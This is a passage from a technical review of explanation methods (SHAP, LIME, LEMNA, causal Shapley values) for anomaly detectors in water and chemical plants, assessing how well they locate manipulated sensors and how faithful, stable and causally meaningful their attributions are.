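SHAP has a clearer advantage over the raw errors when the detector misses an attack. With the window placed at the start of the manipulation, SHAP's AvgRank for the CNN's missed attacks was 0.172, almost the same as for the detected ones. The AvgRank of the raw errors rose from 0.164 for detected attacks to 0.334 for missed ones. The pattern was similar for the other two networks, and LEMNA again did better than SHAP.

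This makes sense because an attack goes undetected when the errors are small, and small errors contain little information about where it took place. SHAP does not need a large error, because a false reading can strongly influence a forecast even when that forecast is close to the observed value. Across detected and missed attacks, SHAP averages about 0.169 for the CNN and the raw errors average about 0.222.

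Fung and colleagues therefore recommend using attributions after an incident as well as during it. Many plants keep their past readings in a database called a historian, and an engineer could compute attributions for several windows around the time something seems to have gone wrong. But this requires another sign of trouble, such as an overflowing tank or a customer complaint, since the detector gave none. Applying SHAP to every window would produce a ranking each time, even when nothing was wrong.

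### What happened to LIME

LIME is missing from these results because Fung and colleagues dropped it after a preliminary benchmark. They ran the network on a window of normal data and treated the forecast as the true next state, so the error was zero. Then they shifted one variable in the window by two standard deviations and ran the network again. The shift was the only possible source of error, so a correct attribution would rank that variable first.

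They repeated this for every variable and every combination of the three networks and three plants. The saliency map, SHAP and LEMNA performed best. LIME did worse than SHAP and LEMNA because, according to the team, its linear model cannot capture how a plant's variables interact. For the CNN trained on SWaT, the shifted variable had an average rank of 2.6 with SHAP, 3.8 with LEMNA and 16.4 with the raw errors.

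SHAP's lead over the raw errors in this benchmark disappeared in the test on attacks. On the Tennessee Eastman data, SHAP had no lead even in the benchmark. The benchmark also favours attribution methods because it changes the input to the forecast but not the "observed" next state, so the raw error has no false reading of the shifted variable to detect. In a real attack, the false value appears in both places, and the raw error can detect it directly. The benchmark also leaves out the plant's reaction.

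LIME's poor result is therefore a reason to doubt it as an explanation of these networks, but it does not show how LIME would have ranked the components in the 156 manipulations. There is a little evidence in the computing-cluster benchmark by Jacob and colleagues, who applied LIME to an autoencoder. In one example, where a job stopped receiving input, another explanation method, EXstream, described the anomaly by an unusually low value of a single variable related to the number of records processed. LIME listed seven variables but omitted both that one and the variable for records received. This is only one example, from a system without pumps or valves, but the omission would matter to someone looking for the fault.

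The team may also have put SHAP, LIME and LEMNA at a disadvantage by using them to explain only the variable with the largest error. With the CNN, this variable was the manipulated component in 39% of detected cases. In the rest, SHAP explained a different variable and could succeed only if the network relied on the manipulated reading to forecast that variable.

Suppose an attacker falsifies a tank level, which causes a pump to stop and the flow downstream to drop. If the flow has the largest error and the network forecast it mainly from the pump, SHAP would rank the pump first. That would explain the flow forecast faithfully but miss the tank sensor. Running Kernel SHAP on the total error instead might rank the tank sensor higher, because the total includes that sensor's own error. Fung and colleagues did not try this, but their saliency maps did explain the total error and were less accurate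 than SHAP at the time of the alarm, so the change might not help.

### Small changes and on/off devices

All methods located large manipulations better than small ones. For SHAP, the correlation between AvgRank and the logarithm of the manipulation's size was between −0.50 and −0.60, so size accounts for roughly a quarter to a third of the variation in its results. This limits the practical value of the good results, because an operator may be able to spot a reading 30 standard deviations from normal without help. SHAP most often gives a low rank to subtle manipulations, where help would be more useful.

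The type of device made an even bigger difference. For actuators with a continuous range of positions, SHAP's AvgRank with the CNN was 0.059, or about third place in a plant with 52 variables, while the raw errors scored 0.306, or about 16th. SHAP's lead was even larger with the other two networks, with scores of 0.054 (GRU) and 0.039 (LSTM). This is probably because a valve that an attacker holds in one position is easy to forecast from its own recent readings, so its error is small. The flow through the valve departs from the forecast, and SHAP can trace that error back to the valve.

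SHAP scored poorly, at 0.275, for actuators that are either on or off. Fung and colleagues attribute this to the methods treating the two states as points on a continuous scale. For sensors, SHAP scored 0.176, slightly worse than the 0.162 of the raw errors.

The gap between the two kinds of actuator may have another explanation. The averages in the paper imply that the continuous actuators were all in the simulated chemical plant and the on/off ones all in the two water systems. The water systems have real noise, and some of their attacks hit several components at once, while the simulated manipulations changed one component at a time. SHAP's AvgRank with the CNN was 0.231 for attacks on several components and 0.151 for attacks on one. Some of the better result for continuous actuators may therefore come from the simulator, so an engineer at a plant with continuously adjustable valves can't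 be sure of getting it. Manipulating both kinds of actuator in the same plant would be a fairer test.

Gradual changes are harder still. Most recorded attacks replace a reading with a constant, which causes a sudden jump. In the simulator, Fung and colleagues also made sensors drift steadily towards the same false value, or added a fixed amount to every reading so that the natural noise remained. For five sensors, all three networks detected every version, so the team could compare the rankings directly.

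The CNN took an average of 200 seconds to detect the constant readings and 1,232 seconds to detect the drifting ones. SHAP's AvgRank rose from 0.223 to 0.362 for drift and to 0.415 for the fixed addition. LEMNA, the most accurate method under ideal timing, rose from 0.117 to 0.551 for drift, slightly worse than a random order. The raw errors were much more accurate, at 0.147 for drift and 0.140 for the fixed addition.

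Five sensors are too few to establish how much accuracy falls, but it fell for every network and every method. The finding also matters for plants that are not under attack, because sensors drift as they age or get dirty. On this evidence, an operator who suspects drift should look at the raw errors before the SHAP values.

### Averaging several rankings

Since raw errors do well on sensors and attribution methods do well on some actuators, Fung and colleagues combined them. For each component, they rescale the raw error, the saliency map's score and LEMNA's score to a common range and add them up:

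sensor: raw error + saliency + LEMNA

actuator: raw error + β × (saliency + LEMNA)

The factor β gives the attribution methods more weight for actuators. Suppose a sensor has scores of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, and a pump has 0.05, 0.2 and 0.15, where the last two scores in each set come from attribution methods. With β = 1, the sensor ranks first with a total of 0.7, against 0.4 for the pump. With β = 2.5, the pump's total rises to 0.925 and it ranks first.

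The combination ranked the manipulated component higher than any single method at most time steps, whether the window began with the attack or ended at the alarm. The team got the best results with β at 2.5 and a delay of 25 to 50 seconds after the alarm, by which time the manipulation filled more of the window. That delay is a small drawback in a water plant, where a tank takes minutes to empty, but it could be too long in a process that becomes dangerous within seconds.

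The gain from this remedy may be smaller at a new plant, because the team selected the range of good values for β (1.5 to 3.25) on the same manipulations that they used to judge the combination. However, a plain average with β = 1 also beat the individual methods, which suggests that most of the benefit doesn't depend on tuning. The combination contains neither SHAP nor LIME, so the result gives a plant no reason to choose SHAP, though it supports using attributions in general, and in particular looking at raw errors alongside them.

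A list from the combined method still omits the manipulated component fairly often. The team asked a few practitioners whether such lists would be useful, and the practitioners mostly preferred longer lists with fewer omissions.

### Later tests

Some of the later work addresses weaknesses that the 2024 experiment exposed, beginning with attacks on several components at once. Avdalović, Khoury and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Network Security Management in Water Systems using FM-based Attack Attribution*, argue that SHAP, LIME and LEMNA miss the interactions between sensors and actuators because they give each device a separate score. Their alternative uses a factorization machine (FM), a type of model that engineers originally developed for recommending products. Like LIME, the method fits a simple model to altered copies of the readings behind an alarm, but this model also contains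 a term for every pair of inputs:

output ≈ b + Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩ xᵢxⱼ

Here xᵢ is a reading, wᵢ is its individual weight, and ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩ is the weight of a pair. The method gives each device a short list of numbers, vᵢ, and calculates a pair's weight by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. With five numbers for each of the 51 devices, it estimates 255 values for the pairs. Estimating each pair's weight separately would be difficult because there are 1,275 pairs. A penalty pushes unimportant weights towards zero.

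The earlier example with one valve and one flow meter shows what the pair terms add. Its score, (flow − 10 × valve opening)², expands to

flow² − 20 × flow × valve opening + 100 × valve opening²

The middle term is the interaction. LIME's linear model cannot represent it, but a factorization machine can, with a pair weight of −20. From this weight, an operator would correctly learn that the valve and the flow meter are abnormal in combination. However, the method ranks devices by adding each pair weight to the scores of both devices in the pair. The valve and the flow meter receive the same −20, so the interaction does not help to decide which of them is at fault.

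Avdalović and colleagues tested the method on SWaT and WADI with CNN and LSTM detectors. They report an average improvement of about 20% over SHAP and LEMNA for attacks on several components, and describe its performance on single-component attacks as strong. Fung and colleagues found an AvgRank of 0.231 for SHAP with the CNN. If the 20% applied to that figure, it would fall to about 0.185, moving the manipulated device in a 51-device plant from about 12th place to ninth. This would be a real improvement for attacks on several components, where LEMNA loses most of its lead, but the operator would still have a long list to check.

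The method is also meant for live use, since the computation needed to evaluate its simple model grows only linearly with the number of devices. But it doesn't solve the timing problem, because the model learns from copies of the readings at the time of detection. If those readings are still mostly genuine, pair terms can't supply the missing information.

*Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) argues that SHAP and LIME usually alter readings without preserving how they relate to other sensors or to earlier moments. Its method instead compares the anomaly with similar normal states from the plant's own data, and it identifies root causes on SWaT more accurately. This result fits the argument that the choice of background data can determine which device ranks first. It also suggests that some of SHAP's errors in the 2024 experiment came from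 how researchers usually run it, and that the same formula could do better with a more suitable comparison.

The finding about raw errors has held up in a very different system. Stanzione, Barbe and colleagues (2026), in *Detect, Explain, Interpret*, recorded 215 runs of a cloud storage system, most of them designed to last about 18 hours, with 171 measurements a minute. They deliberately caused failures by disconnecting disks, blocking or slowing a server's network traffic, and stopping storage programs. Specialists from the company that makes the system checked the labels, which mark only the measurements of the components the team directly disturbed.

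The team tested 18 detectors, then used each measurement's contribution to the anomaly score to examine how well the best detectors located the failures. They scored the results with NDCG, which gives the most credit for a correct measurement ranked first, half as much for one ranked third and a third as much for one ranked seventh. By this measure, the detectors' own contributions located the failures hardly better than chance.

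As with late alarms in a water plant, part of the difficulty is that the disturbance spreads. A server failure affects measurements throughout the system, but the labels mark only the source, so a detector that responds to every affected measurement scores poorly. A disk failure, by contrast, may cause only a slight disturbance, because the system is built to cope with losing a disk. Stanzione and colleagues did not apply SHAP or LIME to these detectors, so their result supports the 2024 warning about raw scores but does not show whether an added explanation would improve on them.

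A detector's own ranking of inputs can also fail on artificial data, where no control system spreads the disturbance. *Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (2026) tests the ranking an isolation forest produces from its own trees, using anomalies whose responsible inputs the researchers had set. The score is the chance that a responsible input ranks above one that isn't, so a random order scores 0.5. The forest scored 0.498 when the anomalies lay along the axes of the data and 0.499 when they lay at an angle. ECOD, which scores each variable separately, gave a far better ranking.

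The later tests narrow the main result of 2024 without overturning it. Raw errors are hard to beat with the forecasting networks in the water and chemical plants, but are a weak standard with some other detectors and systems. A plant considering SHAP can check which case applies by manipulating a few of its own components, in a simulator or during maintenance, and comparing SHAP's ranking with the detector's own each time. These tests should include small changes, slow drift and on/off devices.

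## Measurements of faithfulness, stability and agreement

Few plants can stage enough faults to measure localisation accuracy, so researchers often use tests that require no known fault. They replace the readings that an explanation ranks highest and see how the anomaly score changes, recompute the explanation under slightly different conditions, or compare it with one from another method. These tests are easy to run and can expose a bad explanation, but a crew that relies on an explanation that passes them all may still go to the wrong device.

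### Replacing the top-ranked inputs

A replacement test is meant to measure faithfulness. The researcher replaces the highest-ranked readings with ordinary values and runs the detector again. If the explanation describes the detector well, the anomaly score should fall further than it does when the same number of randomly chosen readings are replaced.

In the stuck-sensor example, the valve is at 0.9, the flow sensor has stuck at 5, and the score is 16. With the baseline (0.5, 5), SHAP attributes the whole score to the healthy valve. Replacing the valve reading with 0.5 brings the score to 0, so the explanation passes the test. With the baseline (0.9, 9), SHAP attributes the whole score to the flow sensor, and replacing its reading with 9 also brings the score to 0. The two explanations contradict each other, but both pass because each test takes its replacement values from the baseline that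 the explanation used.

A more thorough version replaces many random sets of inputs and correlates the fall in the score with the sum of the replaced inputs' attributions. *Assessment of Explainable Anomaly Detection for Monitoring of Cold Rolling Process* (Jakubowski, Stanisz and colleagues, 2024) applied this test to a simulated mill that rolls steel strip thinner in four stages. The simulation produced 42 variables and four kinds of anomaly, such as increased roll friction and reduced motor efficiency. The team trained eight detectors and explained their scores with Kernel SHAP, LIME and a counterfactual method, which searches for a nearby observation that the detector would classify as normal. To evaluate each explanation, they replaced 100 random sets of 20 variables.

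SHAP was the most faithful method for every detector. LIME was reasonably faithful for tree-based detectors but the least faithful method for the two autoencoders. The autoencoders were also the two most accurate detectors, so an engineer who picked a detector for its accuracy would have good reason to avoid LIME.

The test favours SHAP, however, because it scores explanations on mixtures of alarm and background readings much like those Kernel SHAP uses to fit its values. LIME fits its coefficients to altered copies near the original alarm readings. The comparison is therefore more informative about what separates the alarm from normal operation than about how the anomaly score would respond to a small change in the readings.

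The simulator also records which fault it introduced, but the team did not score the explanations against that record. The closest they came was measuring how many variables share the attribution. Most explanations spread it over a large share of the mill's variables, but some of SHAP's explanations of motor faults concentrated it on far fewer when the detector was an autoencoder. This is encouraging because a motor fault affects only one variable in the simulation.

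Replacing readings can also create impossible states, such as full flow through a closed valve, so a large change in the score doesn't prove that the explanation was right. Antwarg and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they substituted average values.

In computer networks, protocol rules make many combinations of values impossible. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares standard LIME with a version that accounts for these rules when it samples and repairs altered records. It measures faithfulness as the correlation between the attributions and the effect of replacing inputs with their averages. The score changed sign between the two versions in five of 12 combinations of dataset and classifier. For neural networks, LIME's average score fell from 0.28 to −0.07, while SHAP's hardly changed with the same kind of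 adjustment (0.63 and 0.62). LIME's lower score does not necessarily mean that the adjusted explanations are worse, because the averages used in the test may form impossible records. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, warns that tests based on removing inputs have "severe limitations" as measures of faithfulness, although researchers widely apply them to SHAP and LIME.

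### Fidelity scores that only check a sum

Some studies report a score called fidelity that looks like a measure of faithfulness but checks something much weaker. Nanduri, Hussain and Bui (2026), in *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework*, explained models for two energy tasks. One model detects power-system faults from three currents and three voltages, and the other predicts how much energy a building uses. Their fidelity score for SHAP is

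fidelity = 1 − (mean squared gap between the output and its reconstruction) / (variance of the output)

The reconstruction is the model's average output on the background data plus all the SHAP values. A score of 1 means that this sum exactly equals the model's output for the input being explained. Stability, the other score in the table, measures how little the SHAP values change when the input changes slightly.

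| Task and model | Fidelity | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Power faults, neural network | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| Power faults, random forest | 0.985 | 0.987 |
| Building energy, neural network | 0.998 | 0.719 |
| Building energy, random forest | 0.999 | 0.982 |

Kernel SHAP forces its values to add up to the output, however poor the individual estimates are, so the fidelity of 1.00 does not establish that the explanations are faithful, as Nanduri and colleagues conclude. In the first valve example, the alarm score was 36 and the attributions were 24 and 12. Swapping them, or replacing them with 1,000 and −964, would leave the total at 36 and the fidelity at 1. Fidelity well below 1 is therefore more likely to indicate a software or configuration error than a misleading explanation.

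Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, checked the same sum for 3,240 Kernel SHAP explanations of income predictions. The largest gap was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is rounding error. Patel notes that the sum holds "by construction" and is not evidence of stability.

The score guarantees little, as one record misclassified by the fault detector shows. The SHAP values for this record bring the average output of 0.445 down to about 0, which stands for normal operation. The network had apparently missed a fault, yet the SHAP values add up to its output just as well as they do for a correct decision.

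For LIME, fidelity usually means how closely its simple model matches the detector on the altered copies of the input. This is more informative, because LIME does not guarantee a match. In Patel's experiment, LIME's linear model typically accounted for about 55% of the variation in the output near the person whose prediction it explained, and for less than half in a fifth of cases. Even a good fit would show only that the simple model can imitate the detector on the altered copies, some of which may be impossible inputs.

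### Running the same explanation again

A repeat-run test keeps the detector and the alarm the same and changes only the random numbers used to compute the explanation. Operators normally see a single run, so if a second run would have ranked other devices at the top, the order in which operators check the plant depends partly on chance.

The computing-cluster benchmark of 2020 found that LIME's explanations were unstable. For one anomaly, in which a job had stopped receiving input, the researchers drew five slightly different samples and used LIME to explain an autoencoder's response to each. LIME named three to five of the 19 variables each time, and no variable appeared in all five lists. EXstream named the same single variable every time, but it compares abnormal data with normal data without using the detector, so its consistency is not evidence of faithfulness. Across all the anomalies,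 a typical LIME list contained only four variables, but the lists varied as much as if ten variables had appeared in them equally often.

More recent results are less worrying for models with few inputs. Patel used a random forest with 12 inputs to predict the incomes of 120 people, and ran Kernel SHAP three times and LIME five times on each prediction. Age's share of the total attribution varied about five times as much between LIME runs as between SHAP runs. For both methods, though, the top three inputs were the same in a typical pair of runs. Kernel SHAP sampled 1,500 of the 4,096 possible combinations of the 12 inputs. For a plant with 51 sensors and actuators, the recommended 2,150 samples cover only a tiny fraction of the combinations.

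*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports more serious differences between SHAP runs on income, credit and diabetes data. Each of five runs used 100 newly drawn background observations, and the top-ranked inputs changed substantially between runs, sometimes including the one ranked first. For one refused loan, two runs shared none of their top three inputs, although the model was highly confident in its decision. The explanation of an alarm may therefore vary between runs even when the anomaly score is far above the threshold.

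The team could make the runs more alike by summarising the background data with k-means clustering, which replaces many observations with a few representative ones. But the resulting values sometimes differed sharply from those obtained with the full training data. An engineer who chose settings by repeatability alone could end up with a less accurate explanation.

LIME's stability also depends on the model. *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026) explains predictions made from recorded sequences of process steps. The correlation between sequence length and LIME's stability was −0.66 for a neural network but only −0.16 for XGBoost. The neural network result is a concern for plants, where a window of recent readings can contain hundreds of inputs.

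Identical results from repeated runs don't show that an explanation has found the inputs that matter, and an algorithm that uses no random numbers will always pass such a test. *Extending XReason* (2025), a study of network intrusions, reported identical results from two runs of SHAP. It also compared SHAP and LIME rankings with those of a logic-based method that finds minimal sets of inputs responsible for a prediction. The average correlation was 0.14 for SHAP and 0.18 for LIME. This does not prove that SHAP was wrong, since it defines importance differently from the logic-based method.

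A few runs give only a rough estimate of the variation. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) uses 50 runs for each observation and includes random explanations for comparison. At 40 seconds per explanation, as in the autoencoder study by Oswal and colleagues, 50 runs would take over half an hour. That is too slow during an incident, but an engineer could do the runs beforehand on a few past alarms to find out how far to trust a single run.

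### Small changes to the readings

Sensors are noisy, and an explanation is of little use if ordinary noise reorders it. Jakubowski and colleagues made ten slightly altered copies of each anomaly and recorded the largest value of

(change in the attributions) / (change in the readings)

A low value means a stable explanation. SHAP was the most stable method in most cases. LIME was about as stable as SHAP with three of the eight detectors when it could use all 42 variables, but limiting it to ten made it much less stable. Operators might well prefer the shorter list, so there is a trade-off between readability and stability.

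This ratio can be high because of random sampling rather than sensitivity to the readings. Suppose sampling alone changes an attribution by 0.01. That adds about 0.1 to the ratio if the readings changed by 0.1, but about 10 if they changed by 0.001. A method that uses random sampling will therefore look less stable when the change in the readings is smaller.

Patel recommends measuring how much an explanation varies between runs on unchanged data, then comparing the effect of any other change with that variation. In the income experiment, Patel grouped ages into three, five or ten bands before passing them to the forest. The grouping typically changed SHAP's value for age 2.4 to 59 times as much as it varied between runs. LIME's change exceeded its variation between runs in only two of six cases, so without the comparison a researcher could have mistaken noise for an effect of the bands.

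The bands changed the predicted class for at most 5.8% of people, and the top three inputs typically stayed the same. The sizes of the attributions clearly differed, but an operator who needs only a shortlist would not have noticed. Hwang and colleagues found the opposite between runs, where the total change in the values could look small even though the top-ranked inputs were different. A stability test should therefore report both the values and the ranking.

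The stability scores that Nanduri and colleagues report also come from altering the input. They divide the average change in the SHAP values by the average size of those values and subtract the result from 1. A score of 0.719 for the building-energy network therefore means that the average change was 28% of the average size. They attribute this partly to building type, a category that strongly influences the prediction. The score also depends on the size of the alteration, which they describe only as small.

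The fault detector's 0.998 is easier to achieve. A classifier that is right 99% of the time probably gives outputs close to 0 or 1 for most records, so a small change in a current or voltage would hardly affect them. The explanation could be much less stable near the boundary between normal and faulty, where an operator has most reason to question the alarm. An average over all records can hide this. An explanation that gave every record the same attributions would score a perfect 1.

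### Changing the background data

An engineer can also draw several sets of normal background data and check whether the same device ranks first each time. In the stuck-sensor example, SHAP ranks the healthy valve first whenever the average valve opening in the background data is below 0.7. If the valve never opened past 0.7 while the engineer was collecting data, every set would put the valve first, and the ranking would be stable but wrong.

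Noorchenarboo and Grolinger reduced the variability of explanations by an average of 38% by matching the background data to each energy anomaly. They tested several SHAP variants and LIME on data from a home, a factory, a clinic, a shop and an office. The reduction varied widely between methods, averaging 47% for Kernel SHAP and 25% for LIME. The paper's conclusion gives the range as 26.1% to 80.3%, but its table also includes several smaller reductions, down to 4.2% for LIME at the shop.

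Their measure of variability is the standard deviation of the attributions across all the anomalies that the model detected, not across repeated explanations of the same anomaly. A method would therefore score better on this measure if it gave the same explanation for a faulty appliance and a window left open in winter, even though the two ought to have different explanations.

Smaller SHAP values may also explain part of the reduction. When the background resembles the anomaly, the difference that SHAP divides among the inputs tends to be smaller, which makes the values smaller too. Halving every value would cut the standard deviation by 50% without changing the ranking.

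In one example, the model predicted energy use of 1.60 for the home, but the actual value was 4.75. With random background data, SHAP ranked date and time features, such as the month, highest. With similar background data, it gave more importance to earlier energy use and the weather. Noorchenarboo and Grolinger consider the second explanation more relevant, and they may be right, since comparing a winter evening with other winter evenings removes the effect of the season. But the lower variability is not evidence that the explanation is more relevant, because variability would also be lower if the method had suppressed a feature that mattered.

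### After the detector is retrained

Engineers retrain their detectors as plants change. Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, examined whether explanations from an old model still describe its replacement. The data were online payments, some of them fraudulent, and the detector was an isolation forest.

Ozechi used ExIFFI, an attribution method designed for isolation forests and their variants. It follows an observation down each tree and, at every split, gives the variable at that split

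credit = observations before the split / observations left on the same side after it

If a split reduces the group containing the observation from 256 to 2, the variable receives 256 / 2 = 128. If 250 remain, it receives about 1. ExIFFI adds up this credit over all the trees and scales the attributions to sum to 1. It needs no background data or altered copies of the observation, but it cannot explain an autoencoder or a forecasting network.

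Ozechi trained a forest on the earliest 60% of the payments and divided the rest into four later periods. In each period, more than half of the 376 features had shifted, but how they related to fraud had not detectably changed. For each period, Ozechi also trained an updated forest on all the data up to that point, then used a replacement test to compare the old forest's explanations with the updated forest's.

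Replacing the old explanations' top five features changed the updated forest's score 72% to 77% as much as replacing its own top five. This gap did not widen over the four periods. The old explanations had become less faithful but were still useful, since replacing their top five had about 14 to 16 times the effect of replacing randomly chosen features. Even replacing the updated forest's own top five changed its score by only about 4%, so a short list covered little of what the detector responded to.

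Explanations of the old forest also became slightly less faithful to it. The effect of replacing its top five features fell by 9% from the first period to the last. Its feature rankings in neighbouring periods remained similar, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.83, so an engineer who monitored only the rankings could have missed the decline.

The result carries over to SHAP in principle, because SHAP values also describe one particular model and an engineer should recompute them after retraining. The size of the loss may be quite different, because replacing a pump or adjusting a controller can change the relationships between a plant's variables, which could make old explanations go out of date faster than they did in the fraud data. SHAP's background data can also go out of date. These changes matter most to engineers who compare new explanations with saved explanations of past alarms.

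Recomputing explanations is easier with a fast method. Jakubowski and colleagues found that reducing SHAP's background data from 100 observations to 20 saved a lot of time without making the explanations less faithful. They also mention AcME, which an earlier study used with an isolation forest to search quickly for root causes in industrial data. A faster method still has to pass the same tests as SHAP, because being fast doesn't make it faithful.

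### When SHAP and LIME disagree

SHAP and LIME can both be stable and still rank different inputs first. Krishna and colleagues called this the disagreement problem in 2022. According to Patel, they found that explanation methods often disagree about the same prediction and that practitioners choose between them by ad hoc rules. When Yar and colleagues explained an attack at a water plant, for example, SHAP ranked level sensors and pumps highest, while LIME pointed to a flow rate and a valve.

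Researchers usually measure agreement by counting the inputs that appear in both top-k lists, or by correlating the complete rankings. The count is informative only when compared with the overlap expected by chance. Two random lists of ten devices from a plant with 51 share about two on average. With only 12 inputs, any two lists of ten share at least eight, so an overlap of 80% would not be evidence of agreement.

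SHAP and LIME can disagree and both be correct, because they measure different things. This happened in the first valve example, where they weighted the two inputs differently. In other cases, LIME may disagree with SHAP because its linear model fits the detector poorly, which an engineer can check from the local fit.

The choice of model can affect an explanation as much as the choice of explanation method. Nanduri and colleagues trained a neural network and a random forest on the building data, and the two were similarly accurate, accounting for 67% and 70% of the variation in energy use. But SHAP ranked building type first for the neural network and floor area first for the random forest. Both explanations may be faithful, since the two models can rely on different inputs. Finding out what drives energy use in the buildings would require evidence from outside the models.

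Agreement between SHAP and LIME is reassuring only if the two methods could have made different mistakes. Both explain the same detector, and both usually alter readings without accounting for how those readings depend on one another. If the detector has learned to rely on readings from a healthy pump, faithful explanations from both methods will rank that pump highly. A developer can also build a biased model for which both methods produce harmless-looking explanations.

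If SHAP ranks a level sensor first and LIME ranks a flow meter first, an engineer can replace each reading in turn with a value consistent with the plant's other readings and see which replacement clears the alarm. If only replacing the flow reading clears it, the alarm depends on that reading, but someone still has to find out whether the meter is faulty or the flow really has changed.

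## Whether an attribution is evidence of a cause

An engineer who changes the flow reading given to the detector learns how the alarm would respond, but not how the physical system would respond to turning the valve that controls the flow. Turning the valve can do harm even when the attribution is faithful and stable.

### A leaking tank

A tank supplies its customers with 10 litres of water a minute. Instruments measure the inflow, the outflow to customers and the level, and a controller adjusts the inlet valve to keep the level constant. Then the tank starts to leak 3 litres a minute, which no instrument measures. The controller raises the inflow to 13 litres a minute, which returns the level to normal. The outflow to customers is still 10, so the inflow is the only abnormal reading.

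Suppose demand was steady while the detector was learning, and its score is the sum of each reading's squared distance from its normal value. The score is now (13 − 10)² = 9. SHAP attributes all 9 to the inflow, and LIME gives the inflow a slope of 6 and the other readings a slope of 0. In the stuck-sensor example, the choice of baseline decided which device ranked first. Here every normal baseline gives the same answer, but a crew following it would still go to a valve that is working properly.

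If the engineer replaces 13 with 10 in the detector's input, the score falls to 0 and the alarm clears. If someone turns the real valve back to 10, the tank loses 3 litres a minute and, starting 900 litres above its low mark, reaches that mark in five hours. SHAP and LIME simulate interventions on the detector, like the first change, but not interventions on the plant, like the second.

The same readings could also have other causes:

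- the inflow meter reads 3 litres too high, and the real inflow is still 10;
- the outflow meter has stuck at 10, although demand has risen to 13;
- the level sensor has stuck just below its target, so the controller keeps adding water to a tank that is already filling up.

Lowering the inflow until the meter reads 10 would drain the tank if there is a leak or a faulty flow meter, but would prevent an overflow if the level sensor is stuck. SHAP gives the same attribution in all three cases because the detector receives the same readings.

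The explanation also depends on when someone computes it. If the controller takes ten minutes to catch up with the leak, the level drops first, and an attribution computed during those minutes gives some of the weight to the level. An attribution computed half an hour later gives all of it to the inflow. The leak never appears in either because it isn't an input, and neither was the warm condenser water in the Tennessee Eastman simulation.

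### What makes SHAP causal for the detector

SHAP values do have a causal meaning, according to Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. They distinguish the true features of an object from the values that someone plugs into an algorithm. The two are normally equal, but an experimenter can change an input while the object stays as it is. The other inputs then keep their values, because nothing in the software adjusts them. In the notation of the causal theorist Judea Pearl, where "do" means setting a value from outside instead of observing it,

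E[score | do(inputs in S = alarm values)] = average score with the inputs in S at their alarm values and the others drawn from normal data

The right-hand side is the marginal average. Lundberg and Lee presented it as an approximation to the conditional average, but Janzing and colleagues argue that it is itself the correct quantity when the question is what the algorithm responds to. Conditional averages do not answer that question, as the example of the two pressure gauges showed.

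The only causal knowledge the argument needs is that the inputs determine the output. Janzing and colleagues state that they are not talking about causal relations between features in the world outside the computer. For the tank, their result supports the claim that the inflow reading raised the score by 9, but not the claim that the inlet valve caused the problem. SHAP software labels marginal values "interventional", which an operator could easily take to mean an intervention on the plant.

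### Causal Shapley values

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, object that marginal values show only direct effects. If a pump drives a flow and the detector looks only at the flow, the pump gets no credit however much it contributed. Their alternative keeps Shapley's formula but changes the game:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ]

When the inputs in S take their alarm values, the other inputs now respond as the real variables would. For example, raising the pump speed raises the expected flow.

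Suppose a detector's output equals the flow above normal, in litres a minute, and ignores the pump speed. The pump is running at a high speed that normally goes with 3 litres a minute of extra flow, and the measured flow is 4 litres a minute above normal. The causal Shapley values depend on how the engineer thinks pump speed and flow are related.

| Assumed relation | Pump speed | Flow |
|---|---|---|
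| Pump speed drives flow | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Flow drives pump speed | 0 | 4 |
| A third factor drives both | 0 | 4 |
| Each drives the other | 1.5 | 2.5 |

In every row, the marginal SHAP values are 0 and 4, and the conditional values are 1.5 and 2.5. Neither set changes with the direction of cause and effect, because the data are the same throughout. The causal values do change, but the engineer has to supply the direction. If the engineer gets it wrong, the causal values will be wrong but will still add up to 4, as the correct values do.

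Heskes and colleagues ask the engineer for a partial order of the variables, such as "supply before treatment before storage", instead of a complete causal graph. For each group of variables that the order leaves together, the engineer must also judge whether a common cause links them or they influence one another. Even a complete graph does not guarantee that the data can answer every causal question.

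A variant called asymmetric Shapley values counts only the orders in which causes come before their effects. In the pump example, this gives the pump 3 and the flow 1, which may suit an operator looking for the start of a chain of events. The variant is also more sensitive to mistakes in the graph. In one example, two equally important inputs each had a value of 1/4. Adding an arrow of zero strength between them changed the values to 0 and 1/2, even though such an arrow represents no effect.

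None of these versions can find the leak in the tank, since they still divide the output among the detector's inputs.

### Tracing an abnormal reading upstream

A more direct approach is to explain the abnormal measurement instead of the detector. Janzing, Budhathoki and colleagues (2019), in *Causal structure based root cause analysis of outliers*, show that the most extreme reading can be the wrong one to blame. Suppose a pressure is 2 standard deviations above normal, and the flow it drives equals the pressure plus random variation of the same typical size. If the random part is 1, the flow is 3, which is about 2.1 of its own standard deviations. The flow is the stronger outlier, although the pressure contributed more. Given the pressure, the flow was only one standard deviation above its expected value, and random variation pushes it at least that high about 16% of the time. Janzing and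 colleagues therefore judge each variable by how surprising it is given its direct causes.

The same reasoning can locate the leak. A causal model of the tank would include its water balance:

change in volume = inflow − outflow + disturbance

With 13 litres a minute coming in and 10 going out, the volume should rise by 3 litres a minute. It stays constant, so the disturbance is −3 litres a minute. If the disturbance is normally within half a litre a minute of zero, this is a large anomaly, even though the level reading is ordinary. The high inflow is what the controller should produce after a drop in level. The analysis therefore points to the tank and its instruments rather than the inlet valve.

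Budhathoki, Minorics and colleagues (2022), in *Causal structure-based root cause analysis of outliers*, turned this idea into a full method. It requires a graph of causes without loops, in which each variable has an equation

X = f(direct causes of X, N)

where N is an unmeasured disturbance that someone can work out from the readings. For each variable, the method asks a counterfactual question. Would the target reading still have been this extreme if this variable's own mechanism had behaved normally? It replaces the disturbance with random draws from its normal range, keeps the others as they were, and recalculates how likely such an extreme reading is. Shapley's formula averages the results over all orders, and the contributions add up to

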